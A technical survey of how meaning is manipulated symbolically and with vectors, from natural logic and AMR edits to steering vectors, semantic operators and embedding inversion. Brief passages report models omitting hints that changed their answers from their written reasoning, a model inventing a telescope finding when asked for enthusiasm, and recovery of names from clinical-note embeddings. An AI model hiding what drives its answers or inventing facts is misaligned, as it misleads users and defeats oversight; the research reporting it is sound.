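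MacCartney and Manning tested their programs on FraCaS, a collection of short inference problems written by linguists. The 2008 version made 27 percent fewer errors than earlier work. The implementation of the extended model reached 70 percent accuracy and 89 percent precision, so it missed many valid conclusions, but most of the conclusions it drew were correct.

### Inferences that the edits miss

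Joining two relations can lose information. "Rex is a poodle" and "Rex is a cat" are in alternation, and so are "Rex is a cat" and "Rex is a dog". If a program goes from "poodle" to "dog" by way of "cat", it joins two alternations. The same two relations hold if "dog" is replaced with "beagle", but a poodle isn't a beagle. The result of the join could be any relation except negation and cover, so the program can't conclude that Rex is a dog. It could have concluded this by editing "poodle" directly to "dog".

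By the definitions in the table, 32 of the 49 ordered pairs of relations determine a single result, as long as no sentence involved is always true or always false. The other 17 leave several relations possible.

Sometimes no sequence of edits avoids the loss. "Not every dog barked" and "Some dog didn't bark" have the same meaning. Suppose there is at least one dog, and we delete "not", change "every" to "some", and change "barked" to "didn't bark". The first two edits produce "Some dog barked", and their joined relation is cover. The last edit also gives cover, because at least one of "Some dog barked" and "Some dog didn't bark" must be true and both may be. Joining cover with cover leaves five relations possible. Repplinger reports that MacCartney proved in 2009 that his system cannot deterministically derive such equivalences between "every" and "some".

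The system also can't combine premises, because an edit sequence starts from one sentence. "Every dog barked" and "Rex is a dog" together entail that Rex barked, but the system can't replace "every dog" with "Rex" in the first sentence unless it already knows that Rex is a dog. It therefore can't directly handle classical syllogisms, which have two premises.

Every derivation also depends on correct information about words. "Happy" and "unhappy" are in alternation, since a person can't be both but can be neither. If a program treats them as negation, it will wrongly derive "Rex is unhappy" from "Rex isn't happy". The 2008 program used a statistical classifier to predict the relations between words, so a person can see which relation it chose but not why.

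Projection depends on the parse, the program's analysis of the grammar. "Every dog didn't bark" can mean that no dog barked or that not all of them did. We can replace "dog" with "poodle" only under the first reading, so applying a correct rule to the wrong reading can give a wrong conclusion.

### Editing a graph of the meaning

Natural logic edits the words directly, and only some edits give a grammatical sentence. Changing "The snake bites the tiger" to the passive, for example, moves several words without changing who bites whom. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) instead edits a graph of the meaning, written in Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR). Nodes in the graph stand for entities and events, and labelled edges show how they are related. For "The snake bites the tiger", the node "bite-01" has an edge labelled ARG0 to the snake, which does the biting, and an edge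 labelled ARG1 to the tiger. The "01" selects one sense of the verb.

If p is the parser that turns a sentence s into a graph, t is the change to the graph, and g is the generator that writes a sentence from the result, the new sentence is

s′ = g(t(p(s)))

Li and colleagues defined five changes, illustrated here with "The small snake bites the tiger":

| Change | Rule on the graph | Possible result |
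|---|---|---|
| Negation | Attach a negative polarity edge to a random node | The small snake doesn't bite the tiger |
| Role swap | Exchange two random nodes | The tiger bites the small snake |
| Removal | Delete a random node at the edge of the graph | The small snake bites |
| Antonym | Replace a word with its opposite | The big snake bites the tiger |
| More general word | Replace a word with a broader term | The small animal bites the tiger |

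The opposites and broader terms come from WordNet, a database of relations between words. Only t, the change to the graph, follows rules. The parser and the generator are neural networks, so a person can read the graph before and after the change but can't inspect how the parser produced the first graph or how the generator produced the new sentence.

An entailment model checks for errors by classifying each pair of original and edited sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Li and colleagues wanted sentences whose meaning had clearly changed, so they kept only pairs the model classified as contradictions with more than 90 percent confidence. This left 13,193 edited sentences.

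Two people each checked a random sample of 200 pairs and judged that the meaning had changed in 98 to 100 percent of them. This is a good result for the purpose, but it doesn't show that the rules worked as stated. If the parser confused the snake with the tiger, the new sentence would still differ in meaning and count as a success. The annotators judged 34 to 45 percent of the new sentences less fluent than the originals and 18 to 36 percent more fluent.

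The filter also conflicts with two of the changes. In natural logic, replacing a word with a more general one gives entailment in one direction in upward contexts and in the other direction in downward contexts. "The small snake bites the tiger" entails that a small animal bites it, so the two sentences can't contradict. Removing a detail usually works the same way, though Li and colleagues point out that it can reverse the meaning if the deleted node is a negation. These two changes account for about 18 percent of the larger dataset. All of those sentences passed the filter as contradictions, so many are probably unusual cases or errors from the parser, the generator or the entailment model.

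### How well embeddings separate a sentence from its negation

Li and colleagues used the edited sentences to test 29 embedding models. Each test has an original sentence, a paraphrase and an edited version. In one test, the original is "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", the paraphrase recommends finding someone similar to Warren to handle it, and the edited version changes "need" to "don't need". A model fails if its embedding of the original is at least as similar to that of the edited version as to that of the paraphrase.

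Models failed on 31 percent of antonyms, 29 percent of negations and 21 percent of role swaps. Role swaps reverse who did what, a distinction that adding word vectors loses. The failure rate was about 10 percent for removals and 9 percent for more general words, although the filter makes these two figures hard to interpret. Choosing at random would fail half the time, so most models do detect negation, but a few did worse than chance on the polarity changes in the larger dataset, getting no more than 40 percent right.

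The likely reason is that models learn embeddings from context. "The dog barked" and "The dog didn't bark" fit the same conversations, and Repplinger cites a 2013 study by Saif Mohammad and others, who found that strongly contrasting words occur in very similar contexts. Training on context alone therefore does little to separate such pairs.

The task is also harder when a paraphrase shares fewer words with the original sentence. The tests came from two collections of paraphrases. In PAWS, the two versions of a sentence share most of their words, and their average word-overlap similarity is 0.9. In the other collection, which ChatGPT wrote, the average is only 0.4. LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, had the highest combined score on PAWS, 0.97, but scored only 0.54 on the other collection. It probably relied on shared words, which are much less help in identifying a paraphrase that is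 worded differently. The best model on the second collection, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.80.

These results correlate only moderately (0.54) with those on MTEB, a widely used embedding benchmark. The model that led MTEB's small models in October 2024 came 20th of the 29. Li and colleagues chose models for efficiency as well as performance, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer and larger ones may separate negation better.

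### Negation as a step on a sphere

The embeddings of a sentence and its negation could be close together and still differ in a consistent direction across sentence pairs. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) looked for such a pattern with a method called RISE.

Many embedding models give every vector a length of 1, so all the embeddings lie on a sphere. Negating a sentence corresponds to a step along the surface from its embedding to the embedding of the negated sentence. We can't average the steps for different sentences directly, because each starts at a different point on a curved surface. RISE therefore rotates the sphere for each step so that they all start from the same reference point. On a globe, this is like turning the starting point of each journey to the North Pole before comparing the directions.

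In detail, let logₙ(v) be the arrow that leaves n in the direction of v and is as long as the angle between them in radians. Let R(n) be the turn that takes n to the reference point. From M pairs of sentences, RISE computes the average arrow

p = (1/M) Σ R(nᵢ) logₙᵢ(vᵢ)

To negate a new sentence with embedding n, RISE turns the average arrow back to n and follows it along the surface:

v* = cos(|p|) n + sin(|p|) R(n)ᵀp / |p|

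Suppose the reference point is (1, 0, 0), the average arrow is (0, 0.5, 0) and the new sentence is at (0, 0, 1). Rotating the reference point to the new sentence doesn't change the second coordinate, so the arrow stays the same and the prediction is (0, 0.48, 0.88). The prediction's cosine with the new sentence is 0.88, and it would be the same for any sentence because RISE always takes a step of the same length.

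Freenor and Alvarez tested negation, politeness and conditionality, which makes a statement depend on a condition. They used 1,000 sentence pairs per change in each of seven languages (English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu), all written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They estimated the average arrow in one language, applied it to new sentences in every language, and measured the cosine between the predicted and actual embeddings of the changed sentence. Across three embedding models, the average cosine was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionality and 0.762 for politeness. By a separate measure, arrows from another language worked 77 to 95 percent as well as arrows from the same language, depending on the model and the change.

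They also used a learned mapping to move arrows from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large to bge-m3, which has a third as many dimensions. The cosines were 0.80 to 0.82 for English, about 0.70 to 0.75 for most other languages and 0.63 to 0.66 for Zulu. The languages ranked in the same order for all three changes, which suggests that the scores partly reflect how well the models handle each language.

As with the kitten and the puppy, these cosines mean little without a baseline. If a sentence and its negation already had a cosine of 0.75, leaving the sentence unchanged would score almost as well as RISE. The random baselines that Freenor and Alvarez report are much easier to beat than that. The prediction for "The dog didn't bark" should also be closer to that sentence than to "The dog barked". Li and colleagues' test measures this, but a high average cosine doesn't guarantee it.

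It is also unclear how much the turning contributes. Freenor and Alvarez compared RISE with mean difference vectors, which average the steps on the sphere without first turning them to a common starting point, and with Procrustes alignment, which looks for one rotation that takes every original sentence to its changed version. BLiMP contains pairs of English sentences with a small grammatical difference, and SICK contains pairs of English sentences labeled with relations such as entailment and contradiction.

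| Method | BLiMP | SICK | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Mean difference vectors | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Procrustes alignment | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

Averaging the differences works about as well as RISE, and the only method that uses a single rotation for all sentences does worst across languages. The results are therefore better evidence for a fairly consistent shift in the embeddings, similar to the analogy offset for words, than for rotation. In the mathematical appendix, Freenor and Alvarez also allow R(n) to be a reflection rather than only a rotation.

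RISE has the same problem with opposites as the offset. Freenor and Alvarez's approximation for small steps implies that negating a sentence twice moves the vector about twice as far in the same direction, instead of returning it to the start. Two 180-degree rotations would return it, but RISE doesn't negate a sentence by rotating its vector 180 degrees.

Two small steps in embedding space have been proved to lead to nearly the same place in either order, and this has been treated as evidence that the changes add up like vectors. Ignoring order is a drawback when operating on meaning. "If it rains, the dog doesn't bark" rules out barking in the rain, while "It isn't true that the dog barks if it rains" rules out only that the dog always barks in the rain. The sentences differ because the negation and the condition are applied in a different order, so a method that ignores order gives them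 nearly the same vector.

### Operations and labels inside language models

A language model can judge entailment without representing how one sentence was changed into the other. For example, "The engineer did not complete the project" and "The engineer abandoned the project" both contradict the premise "The engineer completed the project". A model could represent the two edits differently or represent only that both lead to a contradiction. In *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026) tried to determine which of these happens in four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

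The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 300 examples for each of six operations. Negation, antonyms and changes of quantifier, such as "some" to "no", were supposed to produce contradictions. Substituting more general words, more specific words or words from the same category, such as "designers" for "engineers", was supposed to produce neutral pairs. For each example, they recorded the activation at the last token for the premise with an entailed hypothesis and for the same premise with the edited hypothesis, then subtracted one from the other.

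A simple classifier could identify which of the six operations had produced these differences. At the best layer, it was 84.8 to 99.0 percent accurate, depending on the model and the component, while chance was 16.7 percent. But knowing the label alone narrows the six operations to three. When Aljaafari and colleagues compared only operations with the same label, average accuracy was 54 percent for contradictions and 66 percent for neutral pairs, where chance was 33 percent. The activations therefore contain information about the edit that the label doesn't provide, although directions associated with the label accounted for 88 percent of the variance in the differences.

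That information may be about the wording rather than the inference. Negation usually inserts "not", and the quantifier change often inserts "no", so a classifier could recognise the edit from a single word. Sentence length may also help, since edited hypotheses had a median of 5 tokens for antonyms, 8 for negation and 11 for quantifiers, and this difference remains when the label is held fixed. In one component of Qwen2.5-3B, the classifier was most accurate, at 96 percent, in the model's second layer. Evidence for the model's answer appeared much later, mostly in the final quarter of the layers, so what the classifier found in the second layer probably didn't come from reasoning about entailment.

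To test whether the models use these directions, Aljaafari and colleagues averaged the differences for each operation and added the resulting direction to the activations for unedited examples. The table shows how often this changed the model's answer to the label that the edit was supposed to produce, at the best layer and strength:

| Operation | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
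| Negation | 96% | 6% | 56% |
| Antonym | 78% | 100% | 20% |
| Quantifier | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| More general word | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| More specific word | 46% | 96% | 4% |
| Same category | 16% | 98% | 14% |

The fourth model, Gemma 3, hardly responded, even though the six operations had the most distinct directions in its activations. A direction can therefore be easy to detect without giving control over the answer.

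When steering works, it shows that the direction affects the label, but a vector that simply pushed the model towards "contradiction" would also pass the test for negation. Aljaafari and colleagues tested for this by applying directions from one operation to examples of another. If the directions encoded only labels, they should transfer better between operations with the same label, but the researchers found no reliable sign of this. However, they averaged the results over all layers, including those where steering may have little effect, which could make a real difference hard to see.

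At least one of the published examples is mislabeled. Its premise is "The company hired three new engineers last month", and the edit changes "hired new engineers" to "hired new staff". Aljaafari and colleagues label the result neutral, but the premise entails it, because "staff" is more general than "engineers" and appears in an upward context. If other examples of this operation have the same error, steering a model from "entailment" to "neutral" on them counts as a success even though it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

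## Text operations carried out by a language model

Natural logic and graph edits can only make changes that someone has defined in advance. A language model can follow instructions that nobody has written rules for, such as picking out the paragraphs that complain about a noisy dog. *Semantic Operators* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2024) uses such instructions to build programs. A semantic operator works on a table of texts, and an ordinary sentence specifies what it should do. The paper's system, LOTUS, lets users chain these operators, much as the set-like operations on sentences were meant to be chained.

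### Filter, join, map and aggregate

Let T be a table of texts, l the user's sentence, and M(t, l) the model's response when it receives the text t together with l. Patel and colleagues define the four main operators roughly as follows:

| Operator | Result | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Every t in T for which M(t, l) is "true" | One per text |
| Join | Every pair (t, u) from two tables for which M(t, u, l) is "true" | One per pair |
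| Map | The new text M(t, l) for every t in T | One per text |
| Aggregate | One text, M(t₁, …, tₙ, l), made from the whole table | One or more per table |

Suppose the manager of a block of flats has received these (invented) paragraphs:

| | Paragraph |
|---|---|
| 1 | The beagle in flat 3 barked from midnight until two. I had an exam the next morning. |
| 2 | The lift broke down again on Tuesday, so I carried my shopping up four floors. |
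| 3 | I could hear a dog upstairs all evening. It was friendly when I met it later. |
| 4 | The poodle in flat 7 never barks, and its owner always says hello. |

A filter with the sentence "The paragraph complains about noise from a dog" makes four calls and keeps paragraphs 1 and 3, if the model takes paragraph 3 as a complaint. The manager then joins these two paragraphs with a table of two house rules, "Residents must be quiet after 11 pm" and "Dogs must be on a lead in the hall", using the sentence "The paragraph describes a breach of the rule". The join takes another four calls and returns one pair, paragraph 1 with the rule about quiet.

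Next, a map with the sentence "Describe the noise and when it happened" turns the two paragraphs into "A dog barked from midnight to 2 am" and "A dog was audible all evening". Finally, an aggregate combines these into "Residents heard a dog all evening and a dog barking from midnight to 2 am". The whole program takes 11 calls.

If a table is too long for one call, LOTUS aggregates it in groups, then aggregates the results until one text remains. Patel and colleagues assume that order and grouping don't affect the operation the user's sentence describes. Vector addition has this property exactly, but summarizing with a language model may not, because a detail that the model drops from an early summary can't return in a later one, and the grouping may affect which details it drops.

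### What the accuracy guarantees are relative to

Joining two tables of 1,000 texts each takes a million language model calls if the model checks every pair. LOTUS can avoid many of these calls by using scores that take less computation, from a smaller language model or from embeddings. For each operator, Patel and colleagues specify a slow but thorough procedure, called the gold algorithm, and guarantee that the faster version gives similar results. The user chooses an accuracy target γ and an acceptable probability of failure δ, and the faster version must reach γ with probability at least 1 − δ.

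For example, let γ be 0.9 for recall and δ be 0.2, where recall is the share of correct texts that a filter finds. If the gold algorithm keeps 100 paragraphs, the faster filter must have at least an 80 percent chance of keeping at least 90 of them. A paragraph counts as "correct" if the gold algorithm kept it, even if the model made a mistake. If the model wrongly classifies paragraph 4 as a complaint, a faster filter that rejects the paragraph is counted as making an error.

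The guarantee therefore limits errors from shortcuts but doesn't cover the model's own mistakes. Kang (2025), in *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data*, warns that models can make silent errors, which may be related to what the user wants to study. In one of his examples, an urban planner uses a model to find cars in traffic videos, but the model may miss more of them in bad weather, which is the kind of error a larger sample won't remove.

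Comparing results with known answers gives better evidence. Patel and colleagues tested LOTUS on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, with a short program made of filters, maps and joins. The program's accuracy was more than 12 percent higher than that of FacTool, a fact-checking system with over 750 lines of code. A faster version kept 99.8 percent of that accuracy.

### Compiling a sentence into code

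*From Interpretation to Compilation* (Dong and Wang, July 2026) proposes calling the language model only once per operator. The model receives the user's sentence and the names of the table's columns, and writes a short Python function that imitates the operator. An ordinary computer then runs the function on every text. In the paper's example, the user asks for beginner-friendly courses on machine learning, and the function checks whether a course's title or subject contains a term such as "Deep Learning" and whether its difficulty is "beginner".

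Compiling turns a text operation carried out by a model into a rule-governed one. For the dog complaints, the model might write a function that looks for a breed of dog and a form of the word "bark". Anyone who can read Python could see from the code why it would wrongly keep paragraph 4, about the poodle that never barks, and miss paragraph 3, which mentions neither a breed nor barking.

Dong and Wang used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to compile 100 filters, 100 maps and 100 joins into functions. The functions' results matched those from calling the same model on every text or pair in 91 percent of cases for filters and maps, and 99 percent for joins. The figure for joins probably overstates how well the functions work, because most pairs in a join usually don't match, so a function that rejected every pair would also agree most of the time. F1, a stricter measure that counts only the matches,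 was 0.96 for joins and 0.89 for filters. A join took about 12 minutes with separate calls and 23 seconds with compilation, nearly all of it spent writing the code.

Like the LOTUS guarantees, these percentages measure agreement with the model, not accuracy. Dong and Wang also used ten questions about films with known answers, and could score accuracy on six. Average accuracy was 0.98 with compiled operators and 0.81 when the model judged every text or pair. Disagreeing with the model can therefore improve accuracy, though six questions are very few.

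A second paper by Dong and Wang, from August 2026, describes SemBaker, which decides for each operator whether to compile it. Compiling a filter takes about 25 seconds and a call takes about 2.5 seconds, so compiling saves time from the eleventh text onwards. SemBaker also scans the user's sentence for signs that it requires things like detecting sarcasm or making a subjective judgment, and leaves such operators to the language model. On average, it made programs 4.8 to 6.3 times faster and 5.4 to 10.7 times cheaper, but its effect on quality varied:

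| Task | Score | Model only | With compiled operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on text and tables (HybridQA, in LOTUS) | Exact answers | 39.1% | 43.5% |
| Questions on several kinds of source (MMQA, in LOTUS) | Exact answers | 20.0% | 15.5% |
| Spam in text messages | Accuracy | 97.7% | 95.0% |
| Whether a game review is a recommendation | Accuracy | 87.0% | 68.6% |

Guessing would be right on half the game reviews, so compilation lost about half of the model's advantage over chance. Spam often contains telltale words, while a review can praise a game's graphics and still advise people not to buy it. SemBaker's check probably missed this difficulty because it is based on the user's sentence, and "Does the reviewer recommend the game?" sounds like a simple question.

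### Whether these operations are symbolic

Since semantic operators take text and return text, it is tempting to call them symbolic, like the rules of natural logic. The argument has two premises:

1. The inputs and outputs of these operations are sentences, and sentences consist of symbols.
2. Any operation that turns symbols into symbols is symbolic.

The premise about inputs and outputs is true, but the other is true only if "symbolic" describes what an operation does rather than how. In natural logic, rules about words determine each step. A language model instead works on activations, much like Smolensky's networks, which compute symbolic functions without a symbolic algorithm.

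In the dog filter example, a compiled function and a language model might keep the same paragraphs from a table, but only the function decides by applying rules to words. The two could still differ on the next paragraph, and the manager could not have predicted this from the earlier results. When the model outputs only "true" or "false", it makes the entire judgment using vectors, and symbols appear only in the input and output. When it writes a longer output, each new token becomes part of its input, so symbols are also involved in the intermediate steps.

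There is a good reply to this objection, but it applies to chains of operations, not to single ones. Suppose an operation turns a text x into a text s, and a separate call to the model turns s into y. If the second call receives only s and its instruction, x can affect y only through s. Two inputs that lead to the same s must also lead to the same y, apart from any randomness in the model's choice of words. The model's activations while it wrote s can affect y only by changing s.

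In the example, the aggregate receives only the two sentences from the map. It has no access to the exam in paragraph 1, so if the summary mentioned a tired student, the manager would know the model had made this up. It also can't determine whether the residents heard one dog or two, because the map left out that the barking dog was a beagle from flat 3. Anyone who reads the two sentences knows exactly what information about the complaints was available for the summary.

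This works only if the text is the only channel. A filter returns the original paragraphs, so the map that follows can use everything in them, including details irrelevant to the filter's decision. The next call can also use information from the model's weights, such as what the model learned in training about a famous novel that the intermediate text names.

A text may also work differently for a model than for its reader. In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) built an image classifier that had to express what it learned about each new concept in a short description. The classifier received four images that shared a pattern, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and wrote several candidate descriptions. It kept the one that best fitted the images and used it to judge whether a fifth image had the same pattern.

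The system was right 70 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the best versions without this step and 50 percent for guessing. But the descriptions rarely matched the true pattern. Sometimes part of a description was enough to get the right answer, for instance if it mentioned a circle and only one of the possible patterns involved circles. A reader would have known which words the decision depended on, but could easily have misunderstood the pattern.

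In a similar task with rules for editing words, the system scored 80 percent with its own descriptions and 75 percent with descriptions written by people. The difference may be weak evidence about how machines use language, since some of the people had written things like "I have no idea".

### Written reasoning within a single call

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. As the model produces each token, attention can copy information from the activations at every earlier position, including those of the question. The steps therefore share activations as well as text, so a chain of thought is not purely a series of text operations.

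Anyone with the same model could recompute the model's activations from the question and the written reasoning, so the activations add no information beyond those two texts. But they can hold intermediate results that the model never wrote down, and the model still has access to the question when it answers. The answer can therefore depend on something the written reasoning leaves out, which is impossible if a separate call produces the answer from the reasoning alone.

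Experiments show that such omissions are common. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. When the models changed their answers to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

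Sending the written reasoning to a separate call, without the question, would stop an unmentioned hint from affecting the answer directly. The hint could still affect the answer indirectly by slanting the reasoning. A reader would have all the text that the answer depended on, but wouldn't know why the model wrote it.

### Whether an instruction means what it says

A semantic operator is specified by a sentence, and people may disagree about what that sentence requires, whereas a vector operation such as addition has a fixed definition. Kang gives the example of a social scientist who wants articles "about" COVID-19, which may or may not include an article on the economy that mentions the disease in passing. A model may also interpret an instruction in a way that few people would expect.

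*Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, ICLR 2025) introduces a method for finding such cases, called TED ("thesaurus error detector"). TED compares a thesaurus of instructions that have similar effects on a model's output with a thesaurus of instructions that people expect to have similar effects.

To build the model's thesaurus, TED first asks the model for a text with a certain quality, such as a witty article about cats. Call the result o. TED then takes the neutral prompt x ("write an article about cats") and calculates

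∇ log p(o | x)

This vector is the gradient of the log-probability of the witty article with respect to the embedding of one token in the neutral prompt. It points in the direction in which a small change to the embedding would make the witty article more likely. Jones and colleagues averaged these gradients over 100 prompts to get one vector for "witty", and did the same for other words. Two instructions count as similar if the cosine between their vectors is above 0.93 for one model and 0.98 for the other.

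For the human thesaurus, three people judged each pair of instructions, and Jones and colleagues used only unanimous answers. A clash occurs when the model's thesaurus treats two instructions as similar but people don't expect one to produce the other. To check the clashes, they had the model produce texts with and without an instruction, and asked GPT-4 which text had more of the unexpected quality:

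| Model | Instruction | Unexpected quality | How often it increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Edit to be witty | Harassing | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | Edit to be witty | Incendiary | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | Edit to be humorous | Demeaning | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Write something enthusiastic | Dishonest | 97% |

In one enthusiastic article, Llama 3 claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had just detected water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars.

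A text counts as more harassing if GPT-4 judges it more harassing than the neutral version, even if neither would offend anyone. Jones and colleagues also tested pairs that people found unexpected but that were not selected using the model's thesaurus. With these pairs, the unexpected quality increased in the editing test 44 percent of the time for Mistral and 43 percent for Llama 3. When TED selected the pairs, the averages were 71 and 86 percent. The method therefore finds real patterns, but the 78 percent for "harassing" is less remarkable than it first appears.

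The texts in the editing test were answers to ethical questions, such as ones about athletes who use performance-enhancing drugs. Jokes about such subjects can easily seem disrespectful, no matter who writes them. The people who compared "witty" and "harassing" in the abstract may not have had such texts in mind, so some of the clashes may reflect the topic more than the model's understanding of the word.

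TED also tests for missing effects, such as a "thorough" text that isn't more detailed, but it found fewer of these and they were less reliable. Both models are small by current standards, so the word pairs may not hold for newer ones. TED uses vectors to find a suspicious pair of instructions, then tests the pair on readable texts. This is useful for checking text operations, because a reader can't tell from one witty answer whether asking for wit usually makes the model more hostile.

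### An instruction in words and the same concept as a vector

Instead of asking for wit in the prompt, we can steer the model by adding a vector for wit to its activations, as Aljaafari and colleagues did with their directions for negation and other edits. If A is the activation at one token, z the vector and α a number that sets the strength, the new activation is

A′ = A + αz

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, using 500 concepts in each test. Another language model rated every output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it was fluent, and whether it followed the user's original request. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any rating is 0, so a reply that mentions the concept but ignores the request can't score well.

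Prompting averaged 0.894. The best vector method, ReFT-r1, learns a vector from example texts and averaged 0.543. The difference in means subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, much like averaging the offsets between word pairs. It scored 0.239. Vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate directions, scored 0.165.

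Vectors worked better for recognising a concept in a text than for producing it. On recognition, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the difference in means scored 0.942 and prompting scored 0.929. Aljaafari and colleagues found a similar gap with edits to sentences.

AxBench compared a vector with a paragraph of careful instructions. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the test on the larger model with instructions written by GPT-4o-mini. Its prompts averaged 93 tokens and scored 1.079, almost the same as the 1.075 that Wu and colleagues had reported.

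Later work challenged the low scores for vectors. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that Wu and colleagues chose the wrong directions from the sparse autoencoders. Some directions are active when a concept appears in the input but have little effect on what the model writes. Selecting directions by their effect on the output nearly tripled the score. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also defends sparse autoencoders, but it chooses the best strength separately for each direction and makes no similar adjustment for prompts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises the test because its concepts come from sparse autoencoders and are often very narrow. They may not be typical of what people ask for.

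Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from what a prompt does to the activations. They ran a model on the same response with and without an instruction in the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

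A′ = A + α · max(0, A · w + b) · z

Here w and b are learned along with z. If A · w + b is negative, the vector has no effect at that token. The most successful version does this at every layer and learns to reproduce the activations that the prompt causes. The table gives scores for vectors on two of the AxBench concept sets, with the scores for prompting and the first three vector methods taken from Wu and colleagues:

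| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Vector at every layer, same strength at every token | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Vector at every layer, strength depends on the token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Steering can therefore match or slightly beat prompting on this test. Most of the improvement over earlier methods came from acting on every layer and training the vectors to imitate a prompt, since vectors with a constant strength did nearly as well. On the smaller model, the outputs contained more of the concept but were noticeably less relevant to the user's request. Even the highest score is far below the maximum of 2.

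These vectors are learned from what an instruction does to the model, so they don't provide a meaning that is independent of words. In one test, Heyman and Vandeputte compared different instructions that all asked a model to be sycophantic, that is, to flatter the user. From the tenth layer onwards, steering produced activations closer to those of the original prompt than an equivalent prompt did. Two instructions that mean the same to a reader can thus have quite different effects inside the model.

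Vectors did less well on a test with instructions about format and language. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, prompting was right 86 percent of the time and the best vector method 72 percent. Vectors did slightly better than prompting on two of the four models, and combining them with a prompt improved accuracy on all four. Some instructions contained a number, such as "Include two sections". A single vector for "sections" can't specify whether the user wants two or three, but a prompt can do so in one word.

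## Turning vectors back into text

The analogy rule converts the result of king − man + woman to text by choosing the nearest word in a vocabulary, so it always returns a word from that vocabulary, even if none fits well. A decoder can write new text, but that text may describe the vector wrongly.

### Lists of words and phrases

The logit lens is a kind of nearest-word search for activations. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison with an activation from an earlier layer and lists the tokens that match best.

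Many concepts take more than one token to express. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model prompted to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model probably has to identify the object as a black hole first. A lens can show "black", but this could also be the start of "black coffee". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this, because the sum is the same for "hole black".

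The Concept Lens method takes promising first tokens from a lens and has the model complete them into phrases. It then puts each phrase in a fixed prompt, followed by an unrelated sentence about the capital of France, and records the activations during that sentence. Subtracting the usual activations at those positions leaves a vector for the whole phrase, which the method can compare with the activation being read.

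Gong and colleagues tested this on five models with 2,400 prompts that each hinted at a concept without naming it. The right concept was among the ten best matches in at least one middle layer for 37 or 55 percent of prompts, depending on the lens. A method with a ready-made list of concepts scored 22 percent. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten 80 to 99 percent of the time. Most failures therefore occurred because the right phrase was missing from the candidates.

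### Recovering a text from its embedding

Embedding inversion tries to reconstruct the text that produced an embedding. If enc is the encoder and e is the embedding, the task is to find

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(enc(x), e)

With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible texts of 32 tokens, so a program can't try them all. Vec2Text, a method from Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, makes a guess and then improves it:

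1. A trained network writes a first guess from e.
2. The encoder embeds the guess, which gives ê.
3. A second network, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a new guess.
4. The program repeats the last two steps, up to 50 times in the main experiments.

In an invented example, "The kitten sleeps and the puppy barks" has the embedding (6, 4). If the first guess is "The kitten sleeps", at (4, 1), the difference is (2, 3). This difference has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the embedding of "The puppy barks", at (1, 3), so it is a strong clue to what is missing. The corrector learns from many examples how to turn such differences into changes in wording.

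The table shows how often Vec2Text recovered a text exactly. In the "wider search", the program keeps several guesses in each round instead of one.

| Encoder and text length | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds, wider search | Final cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0% | 41% | 92% | 0.99 |
| OpenAI ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0% | 15% | 61% | 0.99 |
| OpenAI ada-002, about 81 tokens | 1% | 3% | 8% | 0.99 |

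The final cosine was 0.99 in every row, although only 8 percent of the longer texts were recovered exactly. A text can therefore have almost the same embedding as the original and still differ from it. Most of the words were correct even in the longer texts, but the errors may matter. In clinical notes with made-up names, Vec2Text recovered 89 percent of full names but only 26 percent of the notes exactly. In one note, it changed the surname Arntson to Arpson.

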